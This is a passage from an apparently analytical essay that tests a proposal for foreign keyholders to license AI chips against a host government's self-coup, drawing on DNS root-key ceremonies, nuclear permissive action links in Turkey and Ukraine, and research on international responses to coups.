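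An officer then serving pointed out in *Signing the root in public* (2025) that both sites are under one political jurisdiction, so the American government could prevent officers from entering the country or the building. The piece was published by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. The officer suggested considering additional sites near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore. In 2020 ICANN was already relying on the American government's goodwill, and had discussed special guidance with American officials in case it needed help to keep the building open.

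Foreign witnesses could still make it harder for the American government to misuse the key secretly. If officials kept the officers out or cut off the video, specialists worldwide would notice, and resolver operators could stop trusting the key. BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* warns that solemn procedures can inspire confidence while leaving authority concentrated. It considers accountability the part of the ceremony worth copying. This seems right to me only if the people alerted to a problem can act on it, as resolver operators can.

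### Ukraine's request in 2022

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister for digital affairs, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke the Russian domains .ru, .рф and .su, permanently or temporarily. Fedorov (2022) also asked for help revoking the certificates that secure websites under those domains, and for root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg to be shut down. He argued that Russian propaganda had made the war's atrocities possible, and that these measures would help people find reliable information elsewhere.

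Göran Marby, ICANN's chief executive, refused Ukraine's request to cut Russia off on 2 March. He wrote that ICANN had no authority to impose sanctions and that it acted to keep the internet's workings out of politics (Digital Watch, *ICANN responds to Ukraine's request to cut Russia off*). Global policies did not allow it to disconnect a country's domains on its own initiative. He added that the system could not work if one country's request decided what happened inside another, and that such a change would permanently damage trust in it. Olive (2022) explained in a message to ICANN's community, *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine*, that ICANN's role in national domains is mostly to validate requests from the country concerned.

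CircleID's commentary *ICANN, Ukraine, and Leveraging Internet Identifiers* (2022) supported ICANN's position. It called the requested action "institutional suicide", because ICANN existed to keep the internet's administration out of conflicts between states, and added that cutting Russians off from independent news would help Putin. Fedorov had also planned to ask the European address registry to withdraw Russia's internet addresses. Curran's *ICANN Response* (2022) noted that the registry had restated its existing position on such disputes.

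The request tested ICANN as a neutral custodian rather than the officers, who have no say over the contents of the root zone. ICANN declined to act even against a government that had just invaded its neighbour. A treaty could give AI keyholders the authority that ICANN lacked, and could even require them to stop signing after a self-coup. But if countries had accepted the keyholders because they were neutral, the keyholders would still share ICANN's other problem, since they could lose the trust of every other host by using the veto once. The episode also shows how quickly a custodian can face demands to use its position for purposes outside its mandate.

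### The 2026 ceremonies and the new root key

ICANN held its usual four ceremonies in 2026, in El Segundo in February and August and in Culpeper in April and November. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the next for 10 February 2027. ICANN also replaced the root key in 2026, for only the second time. At the April ceremony, the old key was still signing, and the new one had been published but not yet put into use. Staff also prepared signatures that would have let ICANN withdraw the new key, according to the logs in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026).

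The new key began signing on 11 October. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned, although it was assessing reports of problems in some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

The change was slow because resolvers worldwide had to learn to trust the new key. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, staff generated the key in April 2024, published it in January 2025 and put it into use 21 months later. ICANN had postponed the previous change by a year, to October 2018, because many operators were not ready. Replacing an officer, by contrast, is a routine item on a ceremony's agenda and does not require a new root key. This makes it easy to replace a volunteer who dies or retires, but also one who refuses to cooperate. A veto over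 AI chips would require the host's foreign keyholders to be much harder to replace.

### How far the comparison with AI chips carries

The ceremonies are good evidence that people from many countries can meet a regular deadline for years, since ICANN has found enough officers willing to travel to the United States every few months, except during the pandemic. They are weak evidence about whether such people could restrain a government, because little of political value depends on any one signature. At each ceremony, the officers approve a routine set of keys for the next quarter. They don't have to decide whether a leader is abusing power, and no government loses anything when they approve. If they all failed to sign, the damage would be worldwide, so governments share an interest in the signing going ahead. A veto over AI chips would have to stop one country's machines during a political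 crisis, when its government badly wanted them to run.

Copies are also easy to make in the domain name system. The root key is a small file that ICANN keeps at two sites, and the root zone is a public list that any country could copy and sign with its own key, although persuading the rest of the world to trust that key would be difficult. A government that lost access to its AI chips could not copy them, and might need years to make or buy others. It would therefore have far more reason to break the lock on them than to wait.

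The American government has little to gain from openly seizing the root key, because the key is useful only while resolvers trust it, and the resolvers' operators can choose another. By contrast, a host government that seized AI chips and broke their lock could use them, for example to run surveillance systems, whether or not anyone abroad trusted it. Witnesses might catch a government secretly trying to change the chips' rules, but if a leader openly sent soldiers into the data centre, they could only report it.

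## What happened when nuclear weapons stood in one country and their codes lay in another?

The United States has kept nuclear bombs in allied countries since the 1950s, for most of that time under coded locks that the host governments cannot open. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine had nearly 2,000 long-range warheads on its territory while Moscow held the launch codes. These cases are closer to a foreign veto over AI chips than the internet's root key is, because a host government could have wanted the weapons badly enough to seize them. No host is publicly known to have broken the codes, but the codes have never had to stop a determined host on their own. Ukraine gave up its weapons in a deal, and American troops were guarding the bombs at Turkey's Incirlik air base when a coup attempt reached it in 2016.

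### How the locks work

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded switch that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. According to a history on Columbia University's website, the United States first wanted PALs because of its allies rather than its own officers. American inspectors at air bases in Germany and Turkey had found aircraft on the runway with working nuclear weapons on board and German or Turkish pilots in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German base said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot suddenly tried to take off, and Harold Agnew, a physicist on the inspection team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

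The earliest locks had three-digit combinations. Later ones had four digits, and two people could each learn half of the code so that neither could unlock the weapon alone. Newer models took six digits and then twelve, and disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses. An intruder who could try one code every ten seconds would need about 28 hours to try all 10,000 four-digit codes and about 116 days to try all the six-digit codes. The limit on guesses helps even more than the extra digits, because an intruder with only ten guesses at a six-digit code has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it.

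An intruder could also wire around the lock, as a car thief does with an ignition switch. This was fairly easy with the first PALs, which engineers had attached to the weapon's electrical circuits. Designers then buried the switch inside the weapon, and later sealed the lock or the whole weapon in a skin that causes irreparable damage if anyone pierces it. In 1961, scientists at Livermore Laboratory began work on a weapon that would become unusable if someone tampered with its lock, and by 1964 they had shown it was possible. Specialists in the 1980s believed that a person with the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory still could not set it off without the code. A decade earlier, an American admiral had described the aim more modestly, as reducing the probability of an unauthorised detonation. The sealed enclosure that Petrie and Aarne propose for AI chips relies on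 the same principle as the protective skin.

The United States was slow to fit the locks. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, its Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had none. Turkish forces controlled the missiles but not the warheads, so on President Kennedy's orders the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's permission. When fighting broke out in 1974 between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the US defence secretary learned that many tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range weapons meant for the battlefield, had no PALs, and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted the weapons. Fitting PALs to the rest took another two years. As late as 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe had only mechanical locks.

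The unlock code at missile silos inside the United States was for a time 00000000. This suggests that the people responsible worried more about a lock failing to open than about an unauthorised launch. Operators of AI data centres might have a similar motive to weaken their locks, for instance by persuading the keyholders to sign licences that last for years.

A permissive action link (PAL) controls only whether the weapon will explode as its designers intended. It does not stop anyone from carrying the weapon off, keeping it as a bargaining chip, or cutting it open for the plutonium and uranium inside. The US military therefore relies on guards as well as codes. The navy long kept nuclear weapons at sea without PALs, partly because no foreigners had custody of them and there was little risk of capture.

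American commanders resisted the locks for years, but came to accept them because the locks let them disperse weapons across many bases in a crisis and still control their use. A lock can make the owner of a dangerous machine more willing to place it abroad, and the host may prefer a locked machine to none. The arrangement has lasted, and *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 100 American bombs remain at six bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Belgian, Dutch, German and Italian aircrews have an active role in delivering the bombs, which they could do only with the American president's authorisation.

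For decades, these governments have hosted nuclear weapons whose codes another country holds, and none is publicly known to have tried to seize them. This counts somewhat against the prediction that a foreign veto will provoke a seizure. But none of these countries needs a nuclear bomb in peacetime, so the lack of codes barely affects them then. A host government would use AI chips constantly, so it would feel the loss of a licence as soon as the chips stopped.

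### What Ukraine inherited

When the Soviet Union broke up, its nuclear weapons were in four of the new states: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Ukraine's share was the third-largest arsenal in the world. Budjeryn (2022) counts 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, and 44 long-range bombers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types* gives a total of 1,900 strategic (long-range) warheads and between 2,650 and 4,200 tactical ones.

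Ukraine's politicians did not know exactly how many nuclear weapons were in the country. In *Yuriy Kostenko*, an interview in The Ukrainian Week, the former minister who chaired the parliament's commission on the weapons recalled that only the Soviet General Staff knew the numbers. He said his commission sometimes had to use Western figures because they were more accurate than the Ukrainian defence ministry's.

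At first, Ukraine intended to give up the weapons. In July 1990, before independence, its parliament voted almost unanimously for a declaration of sovereignty that committed the country to non-nuclear status, though members had little serious discussion of that commitment. Parliament reaffirmed it in October 1991. Later that year, Ukraine and other former Soviet republics agreed that Russia would take possession of all the Soviet nuclear weapons. Ukraine's tactical weapons were gone by May 1992. That month, Ukraine signed the Lisbon Protocol, which required it to hand over the rest and join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

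Ukraine still had the strategic weapons, including the silos, the bombers and physical access to the warheads, but Moscow kept the launch codes and, according to Asia Times, was unwilling to give them up. A Ukrainian account in the National Security Archive, a collection of declassified and historical documents in Washington, describes Ukraine as the arsenal's "nominal owner".

By the end of 1992, some members of Ukraine's parliament had changed their minds about giving up the weapons. United24 Media's *A timeline of how Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal for peace* describes one group that wanted Ukraine to remain a nuclear state temporarily and another that wanted it to claim ownership and take operational control of the warheads. In April 1993, 162 politicians signed a statement with 13 further preconditions. Ukraine also held back from START, the treaty to reduce American and Soviet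 strategic weapons. Time reported during the dispute that Ukraine had stopped letting Russian engineers do routine maintenance on the missiles.

Supporters of a foreign veto over AI chips hope it would give parliament and the public time to resist their own government. In Ukraine, much of the pressure to take over the weapons came from parliament. Russia, which held the codes, had recently ruled Ukraine and was the country Ukrainians had most reason to fear, so the same may not happen if a group of friendly democracies holds the veto. But the case suggests that overriding a foreign veto can become a popular national cause.

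### How long would it have taken to break the codes?

Senior Russian officers told Time that Ukraine was making every effort to break the codes and would need six months to a year. They thought it was concentrating on about 500 cruise missiles and bombs that aircraft could carry. Their estimate covered only the codes and assumed that Ukraine was already working as hard as it could. The officers also had reason to make the danger look imminent, because Russia wanted the weapons back.

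Later events don't show whether the estimate was right. Some warheads stayed in Ukraine until 1996, more than four years after the Soviet collapse, and there is no public evidence that Ukraine ever gained the ability to use one. Either the codes were harder to break than the officers thought, or Ukraine never made the effort they described. Time also wrote that there no longer seemed much doubt that Ukraine had decided to become a nuclear power, which turned out to be wrong.

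The Kyiv Independent cites a much longer estimate from the 1990s, that Ukraine could have restored its nuclear potential in five to seven years. This presumably meant building an industry that could support a nuclear force. Budjeryn explained in Arms Control Today's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* that only Russia, among the four states, had a complete nuclear fuel cycle, with plants to design and produce warheads. Ukraine would have had to invest in the missing parts.

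These two estimates are compatible because they describe different tasks. A country that broke the codes in a year might have had working weapons for a while, but it would eventually have needed to service and replace them. Ukraine made this problem worse by keeping the Russian engineers away, and Russian officials worried that the missiles were deteriorating.

For AI chips, the time needed to break the lock matters more than the time needed to build a chip industry. Data centres need power, cooling and spare parts, but they can run for years on the chips they already have. A host government that could unlock those chips within a year would get most of what it wanted without making new ones. But a self-coup may succeed or fail within weeks, so a lock that held for only six months could still be very useful against one.

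### Why Ukraine gave the weapons up

Some explanations focus on Ukraine's technical limits. King's College London's *Would Russia have invaded Ukraine if Soviet nuclear weapons had remained* gives three reasons why Ukraine could not launch the missiles or use the warheads, the first being that Moscow controlled the codes, and adds that Ukraine's economic crisis made matters worse. On this view, Ukraine would have been paying to keep an arsenal it could not use.

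However, the codes alone cannot explain Ukraine's changes in attitude, because Moscow held them throughout. Ukraine was willing to disarm in 1990 and 1991, reluctant in late 1992 and 1993, and willing again in 1994. In a review of the period, Harvard's Belfer Center attributes Ukraine's doubts in 1992 and 1993 to fears about its security against Russia and about whether it was getting a fair deal.

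The Trilateral Statement, which the United States, Russia and Ukraine signed in January 1994, partly addressed both concerns. Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations as compensation for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States would help pay for dismantling the weapons. That December, the United States, Britain and Russia promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's independence and borders. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the last warheads left in 1996.

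Kostenko gives more weight to the attitudes of Ukraine's leaders. He told the Kyiv Independent that they still thought in Soviet terms and saw Russia as a "big brother". In *Interpreting the Bomb*, Sinovets and Budjeryn question whether the leaders valued the weapons as a deterrent in the way American strategists would assume. If they didn't, being unable to fire the missiles would have mattered less to them than the money and security they could get for giving them up.

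I think the codes helped mainly by giving the negotiators time. The codes made the weapons much harder for Ukraine to use in a crisis, and probably made trading them more attractive than keeping them. But members of parliament were still demanding control in 1993, more than a year after independence, and it took pressure, compensation and promises to settle the matter.

Foreign keyholders might gain time in the same way by stopping a government's AI chips, but they would also need incentives or threats to use while the chips were locked. Ukraine was a new state in economic crisis, and it badly needed good relations with the countries that wanted it to disarm. Forethought had in mind the United States as the host, which would be far harder to pressure or pay.

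Russia's later conduct may also discourage future hosts. It broke its promises when it annexed Crimea in 2014, and again when it launched its full-scale invasion in 2022. The Kyiv Independent's account of Kostenko's views treats the handover as a fatal mistake. The Lugar Center's *The Role of Nuclear Weapons During the Crisis in Ukraine* argues instead that far worse would have happened long before 2014 if Kyiv had not kept to its non-nuclear policy. It is difficult to know which is right. Either way, a government that did not want foreigners to hold the keys to its chips could cite Ukraine as a reason not to rely on their promises.

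### The coup attempt at Incirlik

Incirlik is an air base in Turkey, 68 miles from the Syrian border, that Turkish and American forces share. In July 2016, about 3,000 American service personnel were stationed there, and the United States used the base for air strikes against the Islamic State group. By unofficial estimates, the base also held about 50 B61 bombs, but American officials refused to confirm or discuss their presence. The B61 is a thermonuclear bomb with an adjustable yield, which at that time ranged from the equivalent of 300 to 170,000 tons of TNT.

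On Friday 15 July, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. F-16s bombed the parliament in Ankara that night. Roth's *Nuclear Security in Turkey* quotes Mark Fitzpatrick of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, who said that the Turkish commander of Incirlik had used aircraft or other assets at the base to refuel the F-16s. The government said that some of the plotters were based at Incirlik and had flown from there.

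Over the weekend, the Turkish government closed the airspace around Incirlik, cut off the base's commercial electricity and arrested its Turkish commander. American air operations against Islamic State stopped temporarily, as The Guardian's *Turkey coup attempt raises fears over safety of US nuclear stockpile* reported. The power was out for nearly a week, until Friday 22 July. During that time, the Americans had to ration water and their commanders ordered them to stay on the base, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a stockpile of America’s nuclear weapons got tangled up*. Turkey's labour minister accused the United States of complicity in the coup, and in late July protesters gathered outside the base to demand that it close.

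The Turkish government could do all this without going near the bombs, because it controlled the airspace, the power supply and the Turkish officers on whom the Americans depended. Wesley Clark, a former commander of NATO forces in Europe, told the Los Angeles Times that the United States could remove the bombs quickly if the situation deteriorated. But removal would have been hardest when the United States had most reason to attempt it, because flying the bombs out while the airspace was closed would have required Turkey's permission or a willingness to defy it.

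### Were the bombs in danger?

After the coup attempt, analysts at the Federation of American Scientists and the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, called for the bombs' removal. Hans Kristensen of the Federation argued that Incirlik was the American nuclear base closest to a war zone, in a country with a deeply divided political and military system. In the Stimson report *B61 Life Extension Program*, Blechman and Heeley (2016) called it an "unanswerable question" whether the United States could have kept control of the bombs in a long civil conflict. They recommended immediately removing all tactical nuclear weapons from Europe, partly because they saw no military use for them. Heeley called leaving the bombs at Incirlik "a roll of the dice", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Think Tank Report*.

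Others judged the risk very low. Eric Edelman, a former American ambassador to Turkey, said he had no concern about the weapons' safety, although he worried that the government's purge had left junior officers in charge of much of the Turkish military. Clark said the electronic locks would make a captured bomb as useless as "a block of concrete".

*U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey*, a US Congressional Research Service report that Roth quoted for the Belfer Center's readers, reached a similar conclusion. The bombs were in underground vaults inside aircraft shelters, protected by double fences, cameras and intrusion detectors. Each bomb was about 12 feet long, so thieves would have needed equipment to move it. Some people had speculated that a determined group with inside help could reach the vaults and eventually disable the PALs. But to use a bomb, the group would have to do this while American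 and NATO forces did everything they could to recover it. The Congressional Research Service judged the probability of success "extremely low".

This judgement depends heavily on the soldiers guarding the weapons. The Congressional Research Service explained that the vaults, fences and locks are designed to delay intruders until security forces defeat them. Kristensen estimated that about 130 people in the American security squadron were fully dedicated to defending the weapons. The judgement therefore gives much less reason for confidence in a lock that no security force will come to defend.

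Robert Peurifoy, a retired engineer at Sandia National Laboratory who designed the first such controls for American weapons in Europe, told the Los Angeles Times that they might only delay a terrorist. "Either you keep custody or you should expect a mushroom cloud," he said, adding that it might not happen overnight. His view is hard to reconcile with Clark's block of concrete, or with the specialists who thought even a national laboratory could not get around the newer locks. The details that would settle the disagreement are secret. It made little practical difference who was right as long as American guards could recover a bomb within hours or days, but it would matter a great deal for AI chips without foreign guards.

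The two sides were also considering partly different dangers. The Congressional Research Service focused on a group trying to steal and use a bomb, while Blechman and Heeley worried about a long conflict in which the surrounding country might collapse. Andreasen, a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, pointed out that American control at such bases depends partly on the host. By his account, the US Air Force has custody of the weapons and looks after the vaults, but the host is responsible for the perimeter and site access. He thought the commander's arrest showed that expert assumptions about security could change "literally within minutes".

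### The debate in 2019 and the bombs that remain

The argument resumed in October 2019, when Turkish forces invaded northern Syria. The New York Times reported that American officials had reviewed plans to evacuate the bombs from Incirlik. One senior official said the bombs had become "essentially Erdogan's hostages", because removing them would in effect end the alliance, while leaving them would prolong a danger that the United States should have dealt with years earlier.

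The Federation of American Scientists' *Urgent* welcomed the review as long overdue. It described satellite photographs from December 2017 and March 2019 that showed a transport aircraft near the nuclear storage area, surrounded by armoured vehicles. The photographs captured either real weapons movements or evacuation drills. The Federation rejected rumours that the United States had withdrawn the bombs after the coup attempt, and doubted that the Pentagon would agree to send nuclear weapons to Incirlik if none were already there.

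Opponents of withdrawal feared that other host countries would question why they should keep American bombs. The Federation replied that this had not happened when the United States withdrew its bombs from Greece in 2001 and from Britain about five years later. Storage vaults in Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands had room for 96 more bombs, but the Federation expected public and parliamentary opposition there and thought the bombs in Turkey would more likely return to the United States. In November, the retired American general Chuck Wald also urged the United States to move the bombs out of Incirlik, as reported in Proto Thema's *US must urgently relocate nuclear weapons in Turkey's Incirlik* (2019).

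Aaron Stein, a specialist on Turkey, doubted that a host would try to build an improvised arsenal from captured bombs (*Tailkits and the Turks*, a podcast with Stein, Pellegrino and Lewis, 2019). This seems plausible, since a few stolen bombs would bring enormous risks and be hard to turn into a reliable force, but unlocked AI chips would be useful at once.

The United States appears to have reduced the number of bombs at Incirlik without ending the arrangement. In *United States nuclear weapons, 2021*, Kristensen and Korda (2021) lowered their estimate from as many as 50 bombs to about 20. The latest estimate, from Kristensen and colleagues in March 2026, is 20 to 30. The base had 90 in 2000, and the coup attempt cannot explain the whole decline because part of it came from a long-term reduction in storage capacity. American officers responsible for nuclear weapons visited in July 2023 to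 discuss Incirlik's role in deterrence, which suggests that the mission continues.

The American government was entitled to remove its bombs from Turkey, and many specialists thought it should. It seems to have left some there at least partly because removing them all would have openly shown distrust. Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, warned in 2016 that withdrawing the bombs because of instability would raise the question of whether Turkey was fit to be an ally.

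### Guards, ownership and time

Incirlik was a limited test, because the Turkish government was the target of the coup. It was trying to regain control of the base from the plotters, and there is no public evidence that anyone on either side tried to get into the vaults. In a self-coup, the government itself would be trying to get past the lock, with the police and courts on its side.

The bombs also belonged to the United States, which had its own troops beside them. A foreign keyholder would normally have no guards at the AI chips, which would belong to the host state or to companies there. It could post soldiers to protect the locks only with the host government's permission, which the host could withdraw. Ukraine is the better comparison in this respect, because it had physical access to the weapons for years and the foreign keyholder could not recover them by force without starting a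 war.

Even so, Ukraine's engineers could have been sure they had unlocked a nuclear weapon only by exploding it. Engineers trying to unlock an AI chip could test it by running a calculation, then change their method and try again. They could study the chip with laboratory equipment for as long as they liked, and a failed attempt would lose them only a chip. A government with 100,000 chips could destroy 1,000 of them in experiments and keep 99% of its computing power. Unlocking the rest could still take a long time if the method required slow physical work on every chip, as it might with the thousands of security blocks in Petrie's design.

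## Would a foreign keyholder act against a friendly government?

Foreign governments often punish soldiers who overthrow an elected leader, but they are much less consistent when the country is a friend or when the leader stages a self-coup by removing the limits on their own power. A foreign veto over AI chips would face both difficulties. Few states would let a rival hold the keys to their computers, so the keyholders would mostly be partners, and their task would be to stop a self-coup. Most of the evidence comes from decisions about aid and sanctions, usually by rich countries dealing with poor ones that depended on them.

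### How states respond to military coups

Most research on coups leaves out self-coups. Powell and Thyne, who maintain a standard dataset, count only illegal attempts by soldiers or other insiders to "unseat the sitting executive", so they don't count a president shutting down parliament.

Western governments penalised coups more heavily after the Cold War. *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov, 2011) examined 210 periods that began with a successful coup between 1960 and 2004. Competitive elections followed within five years in 25% of cases before 1991 and in 74% afterwards. After 1991, Western aid fell by an average of 20% following a coup, and dependence on that aid began to predict elections. In a statistical model that allowed for income and growth, a coup government had a 12% chance of holding elections in a given year if it depended little on aid, and a 30% chance if it depended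 heavily on it.

Goemans and Marinov explain this by treating a coup as a gamble. If lasting power is worth 1 and failure is worth 0, a coup is worth α × β to a plotter who wants to rule without elections, where α is the chance of seizing power and β is the chance of keeping it. Foreigners usually react too late to change α, because the seizure is over in hours or days. But new rulers need money for months afterwards, so foreigners can lower β, which makes a coup less attractive to plotters.

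The same reasoning suggests how reliable foreign keyholders would need to be. Suppose a leader has a 60% chance of carrying out a self-coup and then an 80% chance of holding on, so the gamble is worth 0.48, while staying within the law is worth 0.4. If the keyholders would refuse to sign with probability *r*, and a refusal would end the attempt, the gamble is worth 0.48 × (1 − *r*), which is less than 0.4 once *r* exceeds about 17%. If the leader is about to lose office and staying within the law is worth only 0.1, *r* would have to exceed about 79%. These invented numbers show why unreliable keyholders might deter a secure leader but not a desperate one.

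Foreign reactions can hurt coup leaders. *Even Generals Need Friends* (Thyne, Powell and colleagues, 2018) found that international responses, especially from powerful actors, strongly affect how long coup leaders last in office. But powerful actors don't always punish coups. *Coups d'État and Foreign Aid* (Masaki, 2016) compared successful coups with failed ones to isolate the effect of coups on aid. It found that donors as a group have cut aid after coups since the Cold War, but the United States has been inconsistent, which Masaki attributes to its geopolitical interests.

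### Are friends punished less?

Studies disagree on this question, depending on what they count as a response. *The International Community's Reaction to Coups* (Shannon, Thyne and colleagues, 2015) counts the signals that states and international organisations sent to countries after coups between 1950 and 2011. Coups against democracies and in wealthy states drew more signals. Countries that traded heavily or had a lot of oil did not necessarily get a different response, so the paper concludes that principles mattered more than material interests.

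However, a signal can be a statement with little consequence for the sender, while refusing to renew a licence would be much more like a sanction. In *Not all dictators are equal*, von Soest and Wahman studied the sanctions that the United States and the European Union imposed on authoritarian states between 1990 and 2010. In a summary for Good Authority, a political science website, they report that the overthrow of an elected leader raised the chance of Western sanctions in a given year by 50 percentage points, and that fraudulent elections raised it by less.

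Regimes with more foreign investment and a more pro-Western foreign policy were significantly less likely to face sanctions. Political alignment mattered most when the provocation was something less serious than a coup, such as a disputed election. Zimbabwe's fraudulent election in 2002 led to sanctions, but Hosni Mubarak's overwhelming victories in Egypt did not. An earlier version of the work, *Are All Dictators Equal?* (von Soest and Wahman 2013), also found that Western governments chose vulnerable targets, against which sanctions were likely to succeed.

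The record of democracy-related sanctions suggests that foreign keyholders may be reluctant to use a veto against a rich ally. Between 1990 and 2018, 58% of these sanctions targeted African countries, according to *Countering autocratization from the outside* (Corda and Cassani, 2026). The United States, the host in Forethought's proposal, is far richer than those countries, and its likely keyholders include countries that rely on American troops for their defence.

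### Self-coups and slow takeovers

Self-coups are common enough to study. Goldsmith's *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024) identified 147 between 1950 and 2022, and another 90 incidents that did not fully meet the criteria. Baturo and Tolstrup's *Incumbent takeovers* (2023) used a broader definition, which covers leaders expanding their own power in both democracies and autocracies, and found 495 events in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019.

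Goldsmith's preliminary analysis found that countries that received more aid were less likely to hold competitive elections after a self-coup, whereas Goemans and Marinov found that aid-dependent countries were more likely to hold them after a military coup. Neither dataset directly shows whether foreigners punish a self-coup less than a comparable military coup.

One possible explanation is that donors keep paying. Hafner-Burton and Schneider (2023) argue that aid, trade and investment help elected leaders who are dismantling democracy, because the money lets them buy the support of important people and look successful. It is also possible that donors give more to strategically useful leaders who would have avoided elections anyway. Either way, leaders who extend their own rule seem to benefit. Zhu (2024) found in *Leadership Transitions and Survival* that they stay in power longer than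 leaders installed by a coup.

A survey of aid officials helps explain why a gradual takeover provokes so little response. Swedlund (2017), in *Can foreign aid donors credibly threaten to suspend aid?*, asked 114 heads of aid missions in 20 African countries how their agencies would react to various events. These officials predicted their agency's behaviour rather than giving their own preferences. The percentages who thought a suspension of aid "very likely" were:

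| Event | Suspension very likely |
|---|---|
| Corruption in a project the agency funds | 53% |
| Highly fraudulent election | 38% |
| Corruption elsewhere in the government | 36% |
| Worsening respect for civil liberties | 17% |
| Moderately fraudulent election | 2% |

Aid agencies were most willing to act when their own money and reputation were at stake. In Uganda, donors suspended more than $300 million after $11 million of aid went missing, but only a little over $100 million after the government passed a law punishing some homosexual acts. The gap between fraudulent and moderately fraudulent elections is also worrying, because officials who want to keep paying can describe a fraudulent election as only moderately fraudulent. AI keyholders could similarly play down a leader's decision to postpone an election or arrest some opponents.

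There are exceptions. Swedlund notes that Britain suspended £20 million of aid to Pakistan in November 2007, after Pakistan's government declared a state of emergency and issued a provisional constitutional order. Pakistan was strategically important to Britain, but the sum was small. Cheeseman, Swedlund and O'Brien-Udry (2024), in *Foreign aid withdrawals and suspensions*, also report a broad consensus among researchers that donors rarely withdraw aid at all.

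### Egypt and Niger

On 3 July 2013, the Egyptian army removed Mohamed Morsi, the country's elected president. American law bars most aid to a government after a military coup against an elected leader, and Egypt was receiving about $1.3 billion a year in military aid. Egypt also controlled the Suez Canal and had a peace treaty with Israel. The Obama administration concluded that the law did not require it to decide whether a coup had taken place, and it never did.

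The administration withheld fighter jets, attack helicopters and $260 million in cash that October, after Egyptian security forces had killed hundreds of protesters. It lifted its hold on the jets in March 2015. Within about a week of the coup, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait had pledged the new government $12 billion, roughly nine times the annual American military aid. Goemans (2014), in *A coup for democracy?*, argued that Western pressure worked in the 1990s partly because Soviet aid had disappeared and coup leaders had no other source of support. *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups* raises the possibility that foreign signals make no difference in strategically important states such as Egypt.

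Niger's presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023. The United States, which had about 1,100 troops and a large drone base in the country, paused some aid in August but didn't formally call the event a coup until 10 October. American diplomats had hoped to restore Bazoum by negotiation, and calling it a coup would have restricted cooperation with Niger's army. The junta still ended the military agreement in March 2024, and American troops left.

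Niger's neighbours acted much faster. ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, imposed sanctions within four days, and Nigeria, which supplied most of Niger's electricity, cut off the supply. Several of the bloc's governments had reason to fear that their own soldiers would seize power next. The junta survived these measures too, but they show that nearby states will sometimes cut off something a partner badly needs.

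Keyholders who excused one friendly leader would probably weaken the veto elsewhere. An article on Brewminate argues that American caution over a coup in a closely allied country has similarly carried over into vague statements about later ones. Even when the State Department eventually makes the legal finding that a coup took place, its spokespeople often avoid the word at first, when using it might encourage resistance. Powell and Ben Hammou, in *The International Community, Coups, and Electoral ‘Attaboys’*, write that would-be plotters watch how foreigners responded to recent coups.

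### Turkey's purge and South Korea's night of martial law

Turkey is a better comparison for a veto against a sitting government. After the failed coup of July 2016, President Erdoğan declared a state of emergency that lasted two years. The government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree and arrested tens of thousands of people, including judges, journalists and opposition politicians. In April 2017, Turkish voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that gave the president much more power.

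Turkey's allies complained but kept the main arrangements in place. The European Parliament voted in November 2016 for a temporary freeze in talks on Turkey joining the European Union, but the vote did not bind the member governments, which had agreed a deal with Turkey that March to reduce migration. Turkey remained in NATO, and American bombs stayed at Incirlik.

Foreigners also had an excuse for restraint. Soldiers had bombed the parliament, and any government would have arrested some of those involved. The emergency had a constitutional basis, and parliament approved it. There was no single moment when a legitimate investigation clearly became a purge, so keyholders who had to sign a licence each month could have signed every one while telling themselves that the next month would be clearer.

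South Korea's martial law crisis was over in about six hours, before allies could do much. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, and soldiers entered the National Assembly building. Members climbed fences to get in, and at about 1 a.m. all 190 who had reached the chamber voted to demand an end to martial law. At about 4:30 a.m., Yoon announced that he would lift it.

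The United States had about 28,500 troops in South Korea, but American officials said they had no advance warning that President Yoon would declare martial law. They expressed concern and welcomed his retreat. Their most concrete step, postponing defence talks, came after he had backed down. A foreign veto would probably have been no faster. Even with one-day licences, the chips would have run for another 12 hours on average after the declaration. The veto could have mattered only if parliament had failed to overturn martial law and Yoon had needed AI to govern the next day.

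In *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, the Council on Foreign Relations advises American officials to prepare for such emergencies, because reversing a change of leadership often requires quick and decisive action. Once the new leader is established, officials face a harder choice between punishing the new government and keeping good relations with it. Foreign keyholders would face that choice too, and each licence they signed while waiting for better information would help the new leader consolidate power.

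### Microsoft and Unit 8200

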